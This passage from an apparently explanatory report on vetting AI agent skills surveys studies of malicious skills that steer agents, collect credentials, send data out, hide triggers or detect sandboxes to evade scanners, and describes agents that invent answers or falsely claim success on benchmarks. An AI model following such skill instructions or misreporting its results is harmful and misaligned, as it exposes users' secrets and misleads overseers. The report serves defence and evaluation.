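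The 400 included 262 previously undisclosed skills in three registries that already had security checks: 230 in ClawHub, 25 in Skills Directory and 7 in skills.sh. The registries had not yet confirmed the reports when the paper was written. The team seems to have taken part of its ClawHub collection from an archive, so some of the 230 may no longer have been available to install. The search took place around March, before ClawHub added SkillSpector. The findings are good evidence that the checks in place then missed malicious skills, but they don't measure how well the current process works.

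*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes another search, which covered 134,934 skills from ClawHub, skills.sh and a third catalog, LobeHub. Two reviewers read 359 skills that the team's detector had flagged and confirmed 131 as malicious, including 48 on ClawHub and none on skills.sh, where the team had collected only 2,512. Another 80 were tools for security testing or attack, and 27 were false alarms.

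The reviewers could not settle the remaining 121 skills. The paper's reported precision of 83% excludes both these disputed skills and the security tools, which affects how a deployer can interpret that figure. Judging a skill can be hard even for people with security training who can read its full text.

Etteib and colleagues tested SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner on a smaller sample of 65 malicious skills. SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's scanner caught 10, far worse results than in Yang and colleagues' tests. The sample favored Etteib and colleagues' own detector, which had helped select it. They also describe the other two tools as keyword scanners, so they may have run both without a language model. A deployer who runs either tool should check that its language-model mode is on.

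### Whether to rely on scanning

*The sorry state of skill distribution*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in June 2026, concludes that scanning can't reliably detect malicious skills and that better scanners will help only slightly. The company's testers got harmful skills past the current scanners on ClawHub and skills.sh and past Cisco's scanner. The company strongly discourages using public marketplaces for agents that handle sensitive work. It recommends that organizations curate their own collections, pin versions and control who can add or update a skill. It also suggests existing collections, including its own.

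Koc and colleagues instead conclude from the scanners' disagreements that registries should keep several layers of checks and use each for the risks it can detect. Reputation services would look for known malware, pattern rules for dangerous code, and language models for excessive or undisclosed access. They consider running a skill in a sandbox the most accurate test, but an expensive one for a whole registry. They want people to decide disputed cases. Their employers also have a stake in the conclusion, since OpenClaw runs ClawHub and NVIDIA makes SkillSpector.

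The two sides agree that a pass from one scanner isn't enough, but they disagree, mainly about whether more checks can make an open registry trustworthy. Trail of Bits has the better argument about determined attackers. Most published catch rates come from old attacks or from examples that researchers wrote, and an attacker who designs a skill to pass today's scanners may evade them much more often than those rates suggest. ClawHub has since tightened its process, but it is unclear how much this would help against such an attacker.

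Scanning is more useful for narrowing down a large catalog. Wang's and Etteib's teams each used an automated tool to reduce more than 100,000 skills to a few hundred, which people could then read. A registry of that size has few other options. A deployer who needs ten skills can scan them to decide where to look first, and then read all ten.

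## Watching a component run before trusting it

A scan can show that a skill contains a command for uploading files, but not whether an agent would ever run it. A tester can find out by running the skill in a sandbox and recording what happens. This can expose harmful instructions written in prose as well as harmful code, since an upload leaves the same network record whether the prose or the code caused it.

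The main published studies tested skills. It is less clear how well the method works for tool servers, which Liu and colleagues deliberately left out.

### How a test run works

Suppose a tester wants to check the dice skill. They put it in an isolated, disposable container and add bait, such as a fake access key. They then ask the agent to roll a d20, and they record the files it opens, the commands it runs, the tools it calls and the connections it makes. From the skill's description, they expect one terminal command and a number. If the agent also reads the fake key, which rolling dice doesn't require, the skill is probably the cause.

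The studies follow this outline with different setups. Liu and colleagues gave each skill 60 seconds to run in a container with fake API and SSH keys, and logged network traffic, file access and requests to the operating system. They started skills through their documented entry points and had GPT-5.2 write typical, unusual and adversarial inputs for three to five runs per skill. The paper names no coding agent for these runs. This is a gap because written instructions do nothing until a model follows them.

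In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, a request that matched each skill's advertised purpose. They allowed up to 360 seconds and traced every program the agent started.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* had Claude Opus 4.8 run each skill for up to 300 seconds, with instructions to take only safe, reversible steps. When a skill called for something dangerous, the agent skipped it and recorded the request. This protects the tester but makes the evidence harder to interpret, because an agent may report that it refused to send credentials when the skill never asked for them. The paper therefore gave such reports little weight unless it could trace the request to the skill's files.

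Some studies also limit who can judge a skill malicious or what evidence that judgment requires. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) doesn't let the model that triggers a skill, or the agent that runs it, decide whether the skill is malicious. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) counts a suspicious skill as malicious only if the log contains a concrete trace of harm that the skill caused.

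### What counts as a mismatch

Honest skills also read keys, delete files and contact servers, so a record of these actions proves little until someone compares it with the skill's purpose. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually careful way to make this comparison. The system works out from the skill's description which files, operations and destinations the task needs. It accepts a requested permission only if the task requires it, so a publisher can't widen the limits by asking for more.

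The system then runs each test four times, with and without the skill, in an ordinary environment and in one that contains bait. If the agent does the same thing without the skill, the skill didn't cause it. The system reports a violation only when an action meets all of these conditions:

- The agent completed it.
- It happened only with the skill enabled.
- The skill's files explain it.
- The advertised task doesn't need it.

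The description of one skill for preparing briefings said it would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. Skill Vetter, a scanner that uses a language model to read a skill's files, relied on this description and rated the skill normal. Li and colleagues put bait files in the cleanup folder and ran the task without confirming. The files were deleted when the skill was on but not when it was off, and a repeat test gave the same result. SkillSentry rated the skill malicious, although the deletion could have been a careless programming mistake. The test proved that the description was false, which is reason enough for a deployer to reject the skill.

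If a run never reaches the behavior under test, SkillSentry returns "unresolved". This is better than returning "safe", because a skill that crashes at startup does nothing harmful during the run even if its code is malicious.

### The 98,380-skill study

Liu and colleagues ran far more skills than a careful four-run comparison would easily allow, but still only a small part of their collection.

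| Stage | skills.rest | SkillsMP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 25,187 | 73,193 | 98,380 |
| Matched a warning pattern, then run in a sandbox | 814 | 3,473 | 4,287 |
| Triggered at least one runtime indicator | – | – | 762 |
| Confirmed as malicious | 21 | 136 | 157 |

The runtime indicators included fake credentials leaving the container, connections to undocumented domains, hidden code unpacking itself and unexpected use of administrator rights. Two researchers then separately reviewed all 762 skills, reading the logs and code and comparing what each skill did with its documentation. They confirmed a skill only if both considered it at least probably malicious.

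They did not confirm the other 605, about four in five. Most of these were legitimate tools whose normal work looks like an attack, such as credential managers and security testing programs. Running the skills therefore greatly reduced the reading but didn't replace it.

The researchers also labeled the techniques in each confirmed skill. A skill can appear in several rows.

| Technique | Skills | Share of the 157 |
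|---|---|---|
| Running injected commands or code from outside | 118 | 75.2% |
| Overriding instructions, steering the agent or taking excessive access | 109 | 69.4% |
| Collecting passwords, keys or tokens | 107 | 68.2% |
| Sending data out | 90 | 57.3% |
| Hiding code or instructions | 25 | 15.9% |
| Searching the file system for sensitive files | 12 | 7.6% |

These labels describe what the skills contained, some of which may never have run in the sandbox. For example, two skills stay inactive until they receive a particular codeword.

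The table also mostly describes one campaign. One publisher made 85 of the 157 skills, each imitating a different brand. The publisher assured users that their credentials were never transmitted, but the skills had the agent run code from an outside server. Credential collection and outside code appeared together in 83 of these 85 skills, compared with 5 of the other 72. At most a third of those 72 collected credentials.

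In 115 of the 157 skills, the researchers found at least one capability that a user could not have guessed from the public description. Undisclosed network addresses were the most common. This supports comparing a skill's behavior with its documentation, but reviewers can still dispute the final judgment, as Yang and colleagues did for many of these skills.

The study probably also missed malicious skills. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed and concluded that 93.2% contained triggers that never activated within the 60 seconds. Another 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session, such as storing something in one conversation and using it in the next.

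An appendix calls the 93.2% "dormant malware". Taken literally, that would be roughly 3,850 more malicious skills, about 25 times the confirmed number. This is hard to believe, partly because the 4,130 skills include the 605 that the paper describes as mostly benign. A more cautious reading is that a one-minute run left much of the suspicious material untested.

### MalSkillBench

The 157 skills are too few and too alike for a fair comparison of scanners. Guo and colleagues therefore built MalSkillBench, which contains 3,944 malicious skills. A language model generated 3,214 of them, 703 came from ClawHub, and 27 came from the test files of existing scanners. The collection also has 4,000 benign skills, chosen from the most downloaded skills on ClawHub.

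The team used test runs to check that the generated skills worked:

1. A model writes a malicious skill and lists signs that would show the attack succeeded, such as a connection to a certain address.
2. OpenCode runs the skill in a container.
3. A program searches the record for the listed signs.
4. GPT-5.4-mini separately judges whether the expected behavior occurred.
5. The skill enters the collection if either check confirms at least one expected behavior. If neither does, the model can revise the skill and try again, up to a limit.

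Of 3,757 generated candidates, 3,214 passed. The pass rate was 94.5% for attacks in code and 75.8% for attacks in written instructions. Instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters had the lowest pass rate, at 62.5%.

The paper's description of the whole benchmark as "runtime-verified" is too broad. Two researchers confirmed the 703 real-world skills by reading them. For attacks in written instructions, the agent's refusal also counted as confirmation, on the reasoning that the agent had recognized an attack, so some of these samples may never have caused the intended behavior. The labels seem sound, since two reviewers checked 300 generated skills and agreed with every label.

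Guo and colleagues tested skill scanners in twelve configurations. The table gives seven of them.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's A.I.G. | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| skillscan-security | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
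| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The abstract overstates one weakness when it says the best scanner "collapses" on prompt injection. In the results, Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the attacks in written instructions. Other scanners' detection rates did drop noticeably, and A.I.G.'s fell from 99.2% on code to 74.8% on instructions.

The choice of samples mattered even more. On the 703 real-world skills alone, VirusTotal's catch rate rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, because most of those skills delivered the kind of malware it looks for. Two accounts had published 81% of them. A deployer who reads that a scanner catches nearly 90% of real attacks should therefore ask how many attackers were behind them.

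### Whether running a skill beats reading it

On ordinary samples, the benefit of running a skill depended on the collection. Li and colleagues compared SkillSentry, which runs the skill, with Skill Vetter, which only reads the files. The two performed similarly on MalSkillBench, where SkillSentry caught 94.7% of malicious skills and flagged 2.3% of benign ones, while Skill Vetter caught 98.7% and flagged 3.9% in its better configuration. On SkillTrustBench, both caught more than 96% of harmful skills, but Skill Vetter flagged about half of the benign ones and SkillSentry only about 4%. On a third collection, which contained only harmful skills, SkillSentry caught 99.5% and Skill Vetter 89%.

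The gap in detection was much wider for skills rewritten to evade scanners. Across four collections of such skills, the same configuration of Skill Vetter caught between 0% and 22%, while SkillSentry caught between 76% and 100%. Rewriting changes what a scanner reads, but the skill must still do something harmful when it runs to be useful to the attacker. Test runs therefore help most against determined attackers, where Trail of Bits considers scanning weakest.

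Even SkillSentry must first read the files to determine which behavior to provoke. When Li and colleagues removed this step, the system caught only 8% of harmful skills on one benchmark and 4% on MalSkillBench. These figures probably come from a small sample, since many of the rates in that experiment are exact multiples of 4%. They still suggest that a deployer who tries a skill on a few everyday tasks will usually miss a hidden attack.

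*The Devil Wears Markdown* also found that it helps to combine a skill's content with evidence from test runs. With only the content, its system caught 54 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of 60 benign ones. With both, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged 5. Some of this gain may have come from reading, because Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the files during the test runs, and the smaller models that reached the verdict received its comments.

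### What a clean run can miss

The same skill can behave differently from one run to the next. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, the agent chose which permitted actions to try, so the evidence could vary between runs. Results can also depend on the model. Li and colleagues found that SkillSentry's F1 score on one benchmark ranged from 81.8% to 96.1%, depending on the model behind it. F1 combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Ideally, a deployer should test with the model that will use the skill, and test again after switching models.

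Repeating the test helps, and it is possible to calculate how much. If a behavior appears in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Liu and colleagues ran each skill at most five times. If a skill leaks a file in one run out of ten, five runs have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing the leak.

| Runs in which the behavior appears | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 50 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
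|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3.1% | almost 0% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 59.0% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95.1% | 60.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 2,995 |

The formula also works in reverse. If *n* runs are all clean, a tester can be 95% confident that the behavior appears in no more than 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of runs, which is roughly 3/n. A company that ran the dice skill on 200 requests and saw no network connections could put the limit at about 1.5%. At that limit, a thousand rolls would still produce about 15 connections.

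In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) published a limit of this kind for reading files. They drew 140 skills at random from those their system had rated benign, read every file, and found no missed threats. At most about 2.1% of the skills rated benign should therefore be threats, with 95% confidence.

For test runs, the calculation is reliable only to the extent that the tests resemble real use. One skill in Liu and colleagues' study downloaded further code only under certain conditions, such as administrator rights, the name of a production server or a time outside working hours. In a container that never met those conditions, *p* would be zero, and even a million clean runs would not show what the skill does on a company server at night. An attacker can also have a skill check whether it is running in a container and do nothing harmful if it is.

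A test covers only the tasks the tester tries. If a skill handles both calendars and invoices, testing it only on calendars doesn't cover invoices. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) and *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) also describe how components that are harmless alone can act harmfully together, so testing each component separately doesn't cover the combination.

### Why registries seldom do it

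Cost is the main obstacle to running components in a sandbox before trusting them. Koc and colleagues write that a monitored sandbox run "provides the most accurate signal" of risk, but they recommend it as an addition to scanning because it is expensive and hard to do for a whole registry. Some registries document test runs, such as NVIDIA's comparisons with and without a skill, but these mostly measure whether a component is useful.

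Li and colleagues measured an average of 119 seconds per skill for SkillSentry on a sample of 200, compared with about 2 seconds for SkillSpector's rules. At SkillSentry's speed, checking the 67,453 skills in ClawHub's May snapshot one after another would take about 93 days, or roughly a day on a hundred machines. SkillSentry also used about 190,000 tokens of model input per skill, which comes to nearly 13 billion for the whole snapshot.

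A well-funded registry might manage numbers this large. Pandey and colleagues selected all 6,309 skills they studied for sandbox runs, without filtering them by risk, and finished scanning in about four weeks. But a registry would have to repeat the work for every new version and pay people to review the results. If it applied Liu and colleagues' process and got a similar share of unconfirmed alarms, its reviewers would spend most of their time on legitimate tools.

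A registry's sandbox is also easier to fool than a deployer's. If every upload runs in the same environment, a publisher can study it and write a skill that behaves well there. A deployer's own test is harder to prepare for because it uses different files, tasks and machine names.

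## Weighing signed evaluation results

Few deployers can run every component dozens of times, so many will want to rely on someone else's tests. A signature shows who reported the results, but a deployer still has to judge whether those results apply to their copy of the component, their agent and their tasks, and whether the tests were demanding enough to reveal a problem.

### What a signed result should tie together

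Suppose a testing company signs a statement that the dice skill passed 195 of 200 tests. That number is of little use unless the same signature also covers:

- the component, fixed by a hash or a full commit identifier
- the agent program and the model behind it, with their versions
- the tasks, including some that the skill should leave alone
- the grader, whether a program, a person or a language model
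- the date of the test
- the organization that ran the test, and the version of its testing software

A result for one model may not hold for another, since some models answer without running the dice command. If the tester doesn't disclose the tasks, readers can't tell whether all 200 are slight variations on "Roll a d20". A lenient grader might accept any number from 1 to 20, even one the agent made up. If the signature covers the score but not the skill's hash, someone could attach the signed score to a different skill.

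### How SkillEvaluator tests a skill

NVIDIA tests its verified skills with an open-source tool called SkillEvaluator, which is probably the best-documented system of this kind. The tool's documentation, NVIDIA's *SkillEvaluator*, labels it experimental and divides its checks into three tiers:

- Tier 1 inspects the files without running them. It covers format, license, personal data and hidden characters, and it includes the SkillSpector security scan.
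- Tier 2 looks for guidance that repeats itself within the skill or overlaps with other skills in the catalog.
- Tier 3 has an agent attempt real tasks with and without the skill.

The third tier produces most of the figures that a deployer will see. NVIDIA's *Tier 3* describes a run roughly as follows:

1. The skill's author supplies a file of tasks, each with a prompt and an expected output. SkillEvaluator can also draft the tasks with a language model.
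2. The tool starts an agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, in a sandbox with the skill installed and gives it a task.
3. It runs the same task in another sandbox without the skill, keeping the prompt, model and grading criteria the same.
4. It scores both runs and subtracts the score without the skill from the score with it. NVIDIA calls the difference Skill Lift.

SkillSentry used a similar comparison to check whether a skill caused harm, whereas SkillEvaluator mainly uses it to check whether a skill helps. Some tasks should be unrelated to the skill. For example, an agent with the dice skill shouldn't load it to answer a geography question, and it loses points if it does.

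SkillEvaluator scores each run on five dimensions. NVIDIA's *Reports & Results* describes how it arrives at each score:

| Dimension | What it measures | Who or what grades it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Whether the run avoided unsafe operations, leaked secrets and unauthorized access | Fixed rules applied to the record of the run |
| Correctness | Whether the final answer was right | A language model |
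| Discoverability | Whether the agent loaded the skill when it was relevant and only then | Fixed rules |
| Effectiveness | Whether the agent reached the user's goal and followed the expected steps | A language model |
| Efficiency | Whether the agent avoided wasted steps | Fixed rules |

### What counts as a pass

SkillEvaluator writes its results and an overall verdict to a file called BENCHMARK.md. Under the November 2026 rules, the live results get a PASS if at least one agent scores 0.50 or higher, out of 1, on all five dimensions. The verdict is NEUTRAL if no agent does this but at least one has no score below 0.40, and FAIL if every agent scores below 0.40 on at least one dimension. If a required check didn't produce usable evidence, the verdict is INCOMPLETE.

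A skill needs good results with only one agent to pass, so one that passes with Claude Code can still work badly with Codex. A deployer needs to read the column for their own agent.

An August version of NVIDIA's *Reports & Results* set a higher threshold, requiring 0.7 for a dimension to pass. It also failed any skill overall that lowered the agent's score by 0.05 or more. The current rule has no such condition. NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication* treats the change in score as diagnostic evidence that doesn't override the verdict, so a skill that lowered every score from 0.9 to 0.6 could still pass.

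NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* instructs the company's reviewers not to consider a skill ready for release unless it improves an agent's performance, however well it scores on security. A deployer who sees only the word PASS can't tell whether a reviewer applied this instruction.

The threshold seems especially low for security. Agents without any skill averaged 97 out of 100 on that dimension in August, yet a skill that lowered the score to 60 would still pass. Tier 1 can separately block a skill with high-severity findings, but a large drop in the security score should worry a deployer even if the skill passes.

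### One published report and its signature

cuDF is NVIDIA's library for processing tables of data on graphics processors. The *Evaluation Report* for its skill, which NVIDIA produced on May 29, 2026, covers 13 tasks with two attempts each. Twelve of the tasks called for the skill and one didn't. The verdict was PASS, with these scores (changes from the runs without the skill are in parentheses):

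| Dimension | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 92% (+12) | 100% (0) |
| Correctness | 96% (+10) | 92% (+8) |
| Discoverability | 84% (+26) | 68% (+15) |
| Effectiveness | 90% (+5) | 86% (0) |
| Efficiency | 61% (+24) | 50% (+10) |

The skill appears to help only modestly. The five changes average about 15 points for Claude Code and 7 for Codex. Codex was no better at reaching the user's goal with the skill than without it, and its efficiency score was exactly at today's threshold. The table also has a column that lists 8 for every dimension, although there were 13 tasks, and the report doesn't explain the difference.

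The report leaves out several facts that a signed result should include. NVIDIA has since added most of them to SkillEvaluator, which seems to be a later name for the tool that produced this report.

| Fact | cuDF report, May 2026 | SkillEvaluator, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Name only | Source repository and revision, if supplied; the result files also hold a hash of the skill |
| Agent and model | Claude Code and Codex, without versions or models | Agent and model details |
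| Tasks | Number and type | Details of the task set; the skill's hash also covers the task file |
| Grader | Not named | Model and provider, in the run's settings file |
| Date | May 29, 2026 | Date of the evaluation |
| Evaluator | NVSkills-Eval, without a version | Version and, for a published pass, the exact build |

The grader is still the hardest of these for an outsider to confirm, because its name is in a folder of detailed results that NVIDIA tells skill authors not to commit to their repositories.

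#### Whether the signature covers the report

The signature on the cuDF skill should cover the evaluation report, since NVIDIA signs the whole folder by default and does so after the evaluation. *chore(skills): add NVIDIA skills bundle artifacts* (Musab1233, 2026) includes a copy of the skill with BENCHMARK.md, the tasks and the signature in the same folder.

This conclusion is based on NVIDIA's procedure. The command that NVIDIA suggested for checking its catalog in June would not confirm the conclusion, because it ignores unsigned files and would succeed even if someone had added BENCHMARK.md after signing. The strict check described earlier shows whether the conclusion holds for any particular skill.

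A skill can have a valid signature even if it failed its evaluation. In May 2026, miyoungc's *chore* (2026) added two signed skills for NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running OpenClaw agents in a sandbox. The signatures came from NVIDIA's signing account, but both evaluation reports had the verdict FAIL. An automated reviewer pointed out that the skill cards described the skills as ready for commercial use. Someone who checked the signature and read only the card would have missed the failed evaluation.

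A FAIL isn't necessarily alarming either, and as with scans, the findings are more informative than the verdict. The bundle that Musab1233 submitted includes a failed skill for cuOpt, NVIDIA's optimization software. Its report flagged numbers in the files as phone numbers, but an automated reviewer identified them as solver results in scientific notation.

The signed folder can also contain files that SkillEvaluator's Tier 1 scan skips, namely BENCHMARK.md, the skill card and the folder of test tasks. One practical reason for skipping them is that test tasks may deliberately contain odd or hostile text. But an agent may be able to open any file in an installed skill's folder, so a deployer who reviews a skill by hand should read these files too.

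### The August 2026 results

NVIDIA published its first results for the whole catalog using a snapshot from August 12, 2026. They cover more than 300 verified skills for over 30 products, tested with Claude Code and Codex.

| Dimension | Without the skill | With the skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 46 | 87 | +41 |
| Discoverability | 42 | 82 | +40 |
| Effectiveness | 39 | 78 | +39 |
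| Efficiency | 43 | 78 | +35 |
| Security | 97 | 98 | +1 |

The headline figure is an average gain of 31 points. NVIDIA first averages each dimension over every pairing of a skill with an agent, giving each pairing equal weight. A skill with six tasks therefore counts as much as one with sixty. The overall gain is then the plain average of the five dimensions:

(41 + 40 + 39 + 35 + 1) / 5 = 31.2

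Security pulls this down because it started at 97 and could hardly rise. Without it, the average gain is 39 points.

Discoverability and efficiency have the opposite problem. Both partly measure whether the agent found the skill, read it before acting and used it well, which an agent without the skill can't do. NVIDIA acknowledges this and recommends reading the two scores as evidence that agents use the skills properly. The two dimensions contribute 15 of the 31 points, so almost half of the headline gain comes from measures that put runs without a skill at a disadvantage.

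Correctness and effectiveness are fairer comparisons, and both show large gains, so NVIDIA's skills very likely help agents with these tasks. However, the scores aren't success rates, so an average correctness score of 87 doesn't mean that agents got 87% of the answers right.

### What the averages leave out

An average over 300 skills is a poor guide to any one of them. Average gains by product ranged from about 2 points to about 46. The agent's token use also varied. In two examples, each based on a single attempt, a skill for reducing memory use on NVIDIA's Jetson computers cut it by 77%, while a skill for installing cuOpt more than doubled it.

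#### Too few attempts

Results vary between runs, but 85% of the skills had only one attempt per task and the other 15% had two. NVIDIA gave no confidence intervals. Both limitations matter more for the individual skill a deployer wants to install than for the catalog averages, which combine thousands of runs.

If an agent passes 12 of a skill's 13 tasks, with one attempt at each, the observed pass rate is 92%, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 67% to 99%. That range is valid only if the tasks are a fair sample of what users will ask for.

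SkillEvaluator now calculates such intervals, along with an exact test of whether the skill made a difference. The test considers only tasks where the agent passed in one condition and failed in the other. If the skill had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, so the probability that all *n* of them would go the same way is:

2 × (1/2)ⁿ

For five tasks this is 6.25%, and for six it is 3.1%. At the usual 5% threshold, the test therefore can't detect an effect unless the skill changes the outcome on at least six tasks. One of the signed NemoClaw skills had only six tasks. With one attempt at each, it could have reached the threshold only if the agent failed all six without the skill and passed all six with it.

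#### Tasks and graders

The tasks ship with the skill, so a deployer can read them and run them again. But the skill's author normally writes or approves them, and even a well-meaning author can easily choose tasks that suit the skill. Someone who knows which questions the instructions answer will naturally test those questions, and an agent without the instructions will tend to do badly on them.

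NVIDIA's grading adds further uncertainty because the two fairest dimensions, correctness and effectiveness, are also the two that depend on a language model's judgment. NVIDIA hasn't published how closely those judgments match human ones or how consistently the graders agree. A grader that gives higher scores to answers written in the skill's style could inflate the gain.

#### Security scores and malicious skills

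The security score rose from 97 to 98, so installing NVIDIA's skills didn't noticeably make agents less careful on ordinary tasks. NVIDIA describes the purpose of the measurement similarly.

The score does not test for malice, because a malicious publisher who writes the tasks can leave out whatever triggers the attack. With such tasks, the skill in Liu and colleagues' study that downloaded code only under certain conditions could have earned a perfect security score. The first fifteen versions of postmark-mcp would presumably have scored well too.

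This is a minor limitation while NVIDIA tests its own skills, since NVIDIA has little reason to attack its customers. It would matter much more if unknown publishers could get the same kind of score.

### Whether recorded passes hold up

SkillEvaluator's scores also don't show whether the agent reached its answer legitimately or would reach it again. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examines recorded passes on two agent benchmarks for problems of this kind. It covers whole agents rather than skills, so its figures don't apply directly to NVIDIA's results, but the same problems can affect any test that has an agent carry out a task.

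They applied four checks to each pass:

- Does the benchmark's own grader reach the same result when it runs again on the saved output?
- Did the agent compute the answer or read it somewhere, rather than making it up or copying it when the task required computation?
- Does the agent's claim of success match the regraded result?
- Do five runs of the same task all lead to the same result?

An agent that replied "14" to a request for a d20 roll without running the dice command would fail the second check, though an ordinary grader might well accept the answer.

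Terminal-Bench's tests inspect what an agent has done in a command-line environment. Public runs from five agent configurations had 180 recorded passes, of which 76 (42.2%) survived all four checks.

| Model | Recorded passes | Failed the repeat check | Passed all four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 13 | 27 (57.4%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 12 | 16 (47.1%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 21 | 17 (39.5%) |
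| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 11 | 14 (37.8%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 11 | 2 (10.5%) |
| All | 180 | 68 | 76 (42.2%) |

Unstable results were the main reason for rejection, so most of the rejected passes were not cases of cheating. On the other benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, only 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) were upheld, and regrading and the search for unearned answers eliminated the most passes. Its tasks are long professional ones, and many require specific values, which gives an agent more opportunity to invent a plausible number.

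The results depend little on the judgment of language models. On Terminal-Bench, the regrading and repeat checks alone left 90 passes, and the two checks that use a model removed only 14 more. The team also reviewed by hand all the Terminal-Bench verdicts of unearned answers and false claims, and upheld them all.

A pass that fails the repeat check can still be informative. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding five times in a row, so the check would often reject it. That success rate may be fine for drafting a summary but unacceptable for issuing refunds.

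Five runs are also too few to determine how stable an agent is. Sediqin and colleagues repeated their experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Agents' Last Exam. In one round, results varied on 25.3% of 87 tasks. In the other, which used 50 of the same tasks, results varied on 46.0%.

Deployers usually can't apply these checks to a published BENCHMARK.md because the checks require the full record of each run and the agent's saved output. Those are in the detailed results, which NVIDIA advises authors not to commit. Deployers can't tell from a signature on the summary how the agent got its score.

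#### Two meanings of "passed in three attempts"

More attempts help only if the tester reports them in a useful way. A common measure called pass@k counts a task as passed if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, while a stricter one, written passᵏ, requires all of them to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected results are:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
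- passᵏ = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 34% chance of succeeding in all three. SkillEvaluator reports pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. This is reasonable for someone who can check each result and try again, but it overstates the reliability of an agent that acts unsupervised.

### The Evaluation Context Protocol

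SkillEvaluator works with a handful of agents. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, propose a common interface through which the same test could run against agents built with different software. In the version they described in August, a test program sends three kinds of command: start the agent, advance it one step, and reset it between tests. After each step, the agent returns:

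- the output that the user would see
- the tools it called, with their inputs
- a short account of its decisions that is safe to share with an evaluator

The tester writes the expected results in a separate file, and the agent fails if it misses any of them. For example, the tester could require the dice agent to return a number and to call the terminal exactly as expected. An agent that guessed a number would then fail even though its answer looked right.

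The interface can produce reports, but the team writes that these were unsigned and that anyone who handled one could edit it. The team plans a fix that closely resembles the list at the start of this section. Each report would include hashes of the test file and the identities of the agent version and model, with a separate signature covering the whole report. The team also plans sealed tests, in which the developer can't read the expected answers but the test program can still check them. This would address the problem of publishers tailoring a component to its own tests.

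Even a signed report of this kind could be incomplete when the agent comes from an unknown publisher. The agent's own software supplies the list of tool calls, so a dishonest publisher could leave some out. A sandbox that records activity from outside doesn't rely on the agent's software for this list. The protocol also doesn't yet record what each tool returned.

The protocol is experimental, and its designers have not yet tested whether it catches more faults than checking the final answer alone. For now it is mainly evidence that people building evaluation tools see unsigned results as a problem.

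### Who signs evaluations today

A deployer would have different reasons to believe the same test result depending on whether a publisher, a registry or an independent evaluator signed it.

NVIDIA already publishes signed evaluation results for its own skills. It writes the skills, runs the evaluation, signs the folder and operates the catalog. The signature is good evidence that a score comes from NVIDIA, but no outsider has confirmed the score. NVIDIA has an interest in good results, though it also publishes unflattering ones, such as the failed NemoClaw reports.

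A BENCHMARK.md from a publisher other than NVIDIA deserves more suspicion. The file is plain text, so anyone can write one by hand in NVIDIA's layout. SkillEvaluator adds markers to its result files to record which check produced them, but NVIDIA warns that these are not cryptographic signatures and can't authenticate files from an untrusted party.

Registry evaluations are at the pilot stage. OpenClaw is testing SkillEvaluator on ClawHub for official organizations, and an Evals tab shows the results with and without each skill. If ClawHub runs the tests itself, as NVIDIA's description suggests, a publisher can't invent the scores. But the publisher may still supply the tasks, and neither company mentions signing the results. So a deployer has to trust ClawHub's website to display them correctly, and can't easily check them later against a downloaded copy.

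Other catalogs provide less evaluation evidence. Tessl, a skill registry, has a field for evaluation results beside each skill, but for several NemoClaw skills the entry is "No eval scenarios have been run". In its Hermes Agent, Nous Research tested only the SkillEvaluator checks that read a skill's files before installation.

Signed results from independent evaluators would be the most useful for judging a stranger's component, especially if the evaluator chose the tasks and kept some of them private. None of the registries described earlier documents such a result. Academic teams and security companies test skills independently, but they publish their findings as papers and blog posts, which an installer can't automatically match to the exact files it is about to install. Someone would also have to pay for the tests, and an evaluator paid by component publishers may feel pressure to be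 lenient.

Until such results are available, a deployer can start by repeating the publisher's test. SkillEvaluator is free to use, and the number of runs is tasks × agents × attempts × 2, because each task runs with and without the skill. Testing the cuDF skill's 13 tasks with one agent and five attempts each would take 130 runs, plus grading. Adding a few tasks from the deployer's own work would make the results much more informative, since the publisher couldn't have prepared the skill for them.

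## Attestations about what a component can do

A signed test result describes what a component did on certain tasks. Some researchers want attestations that limit what a component can do on any task, or that prove which program is running on someone else's computer. Most of this work consists of papers and prototypes.

### Four levels of verification

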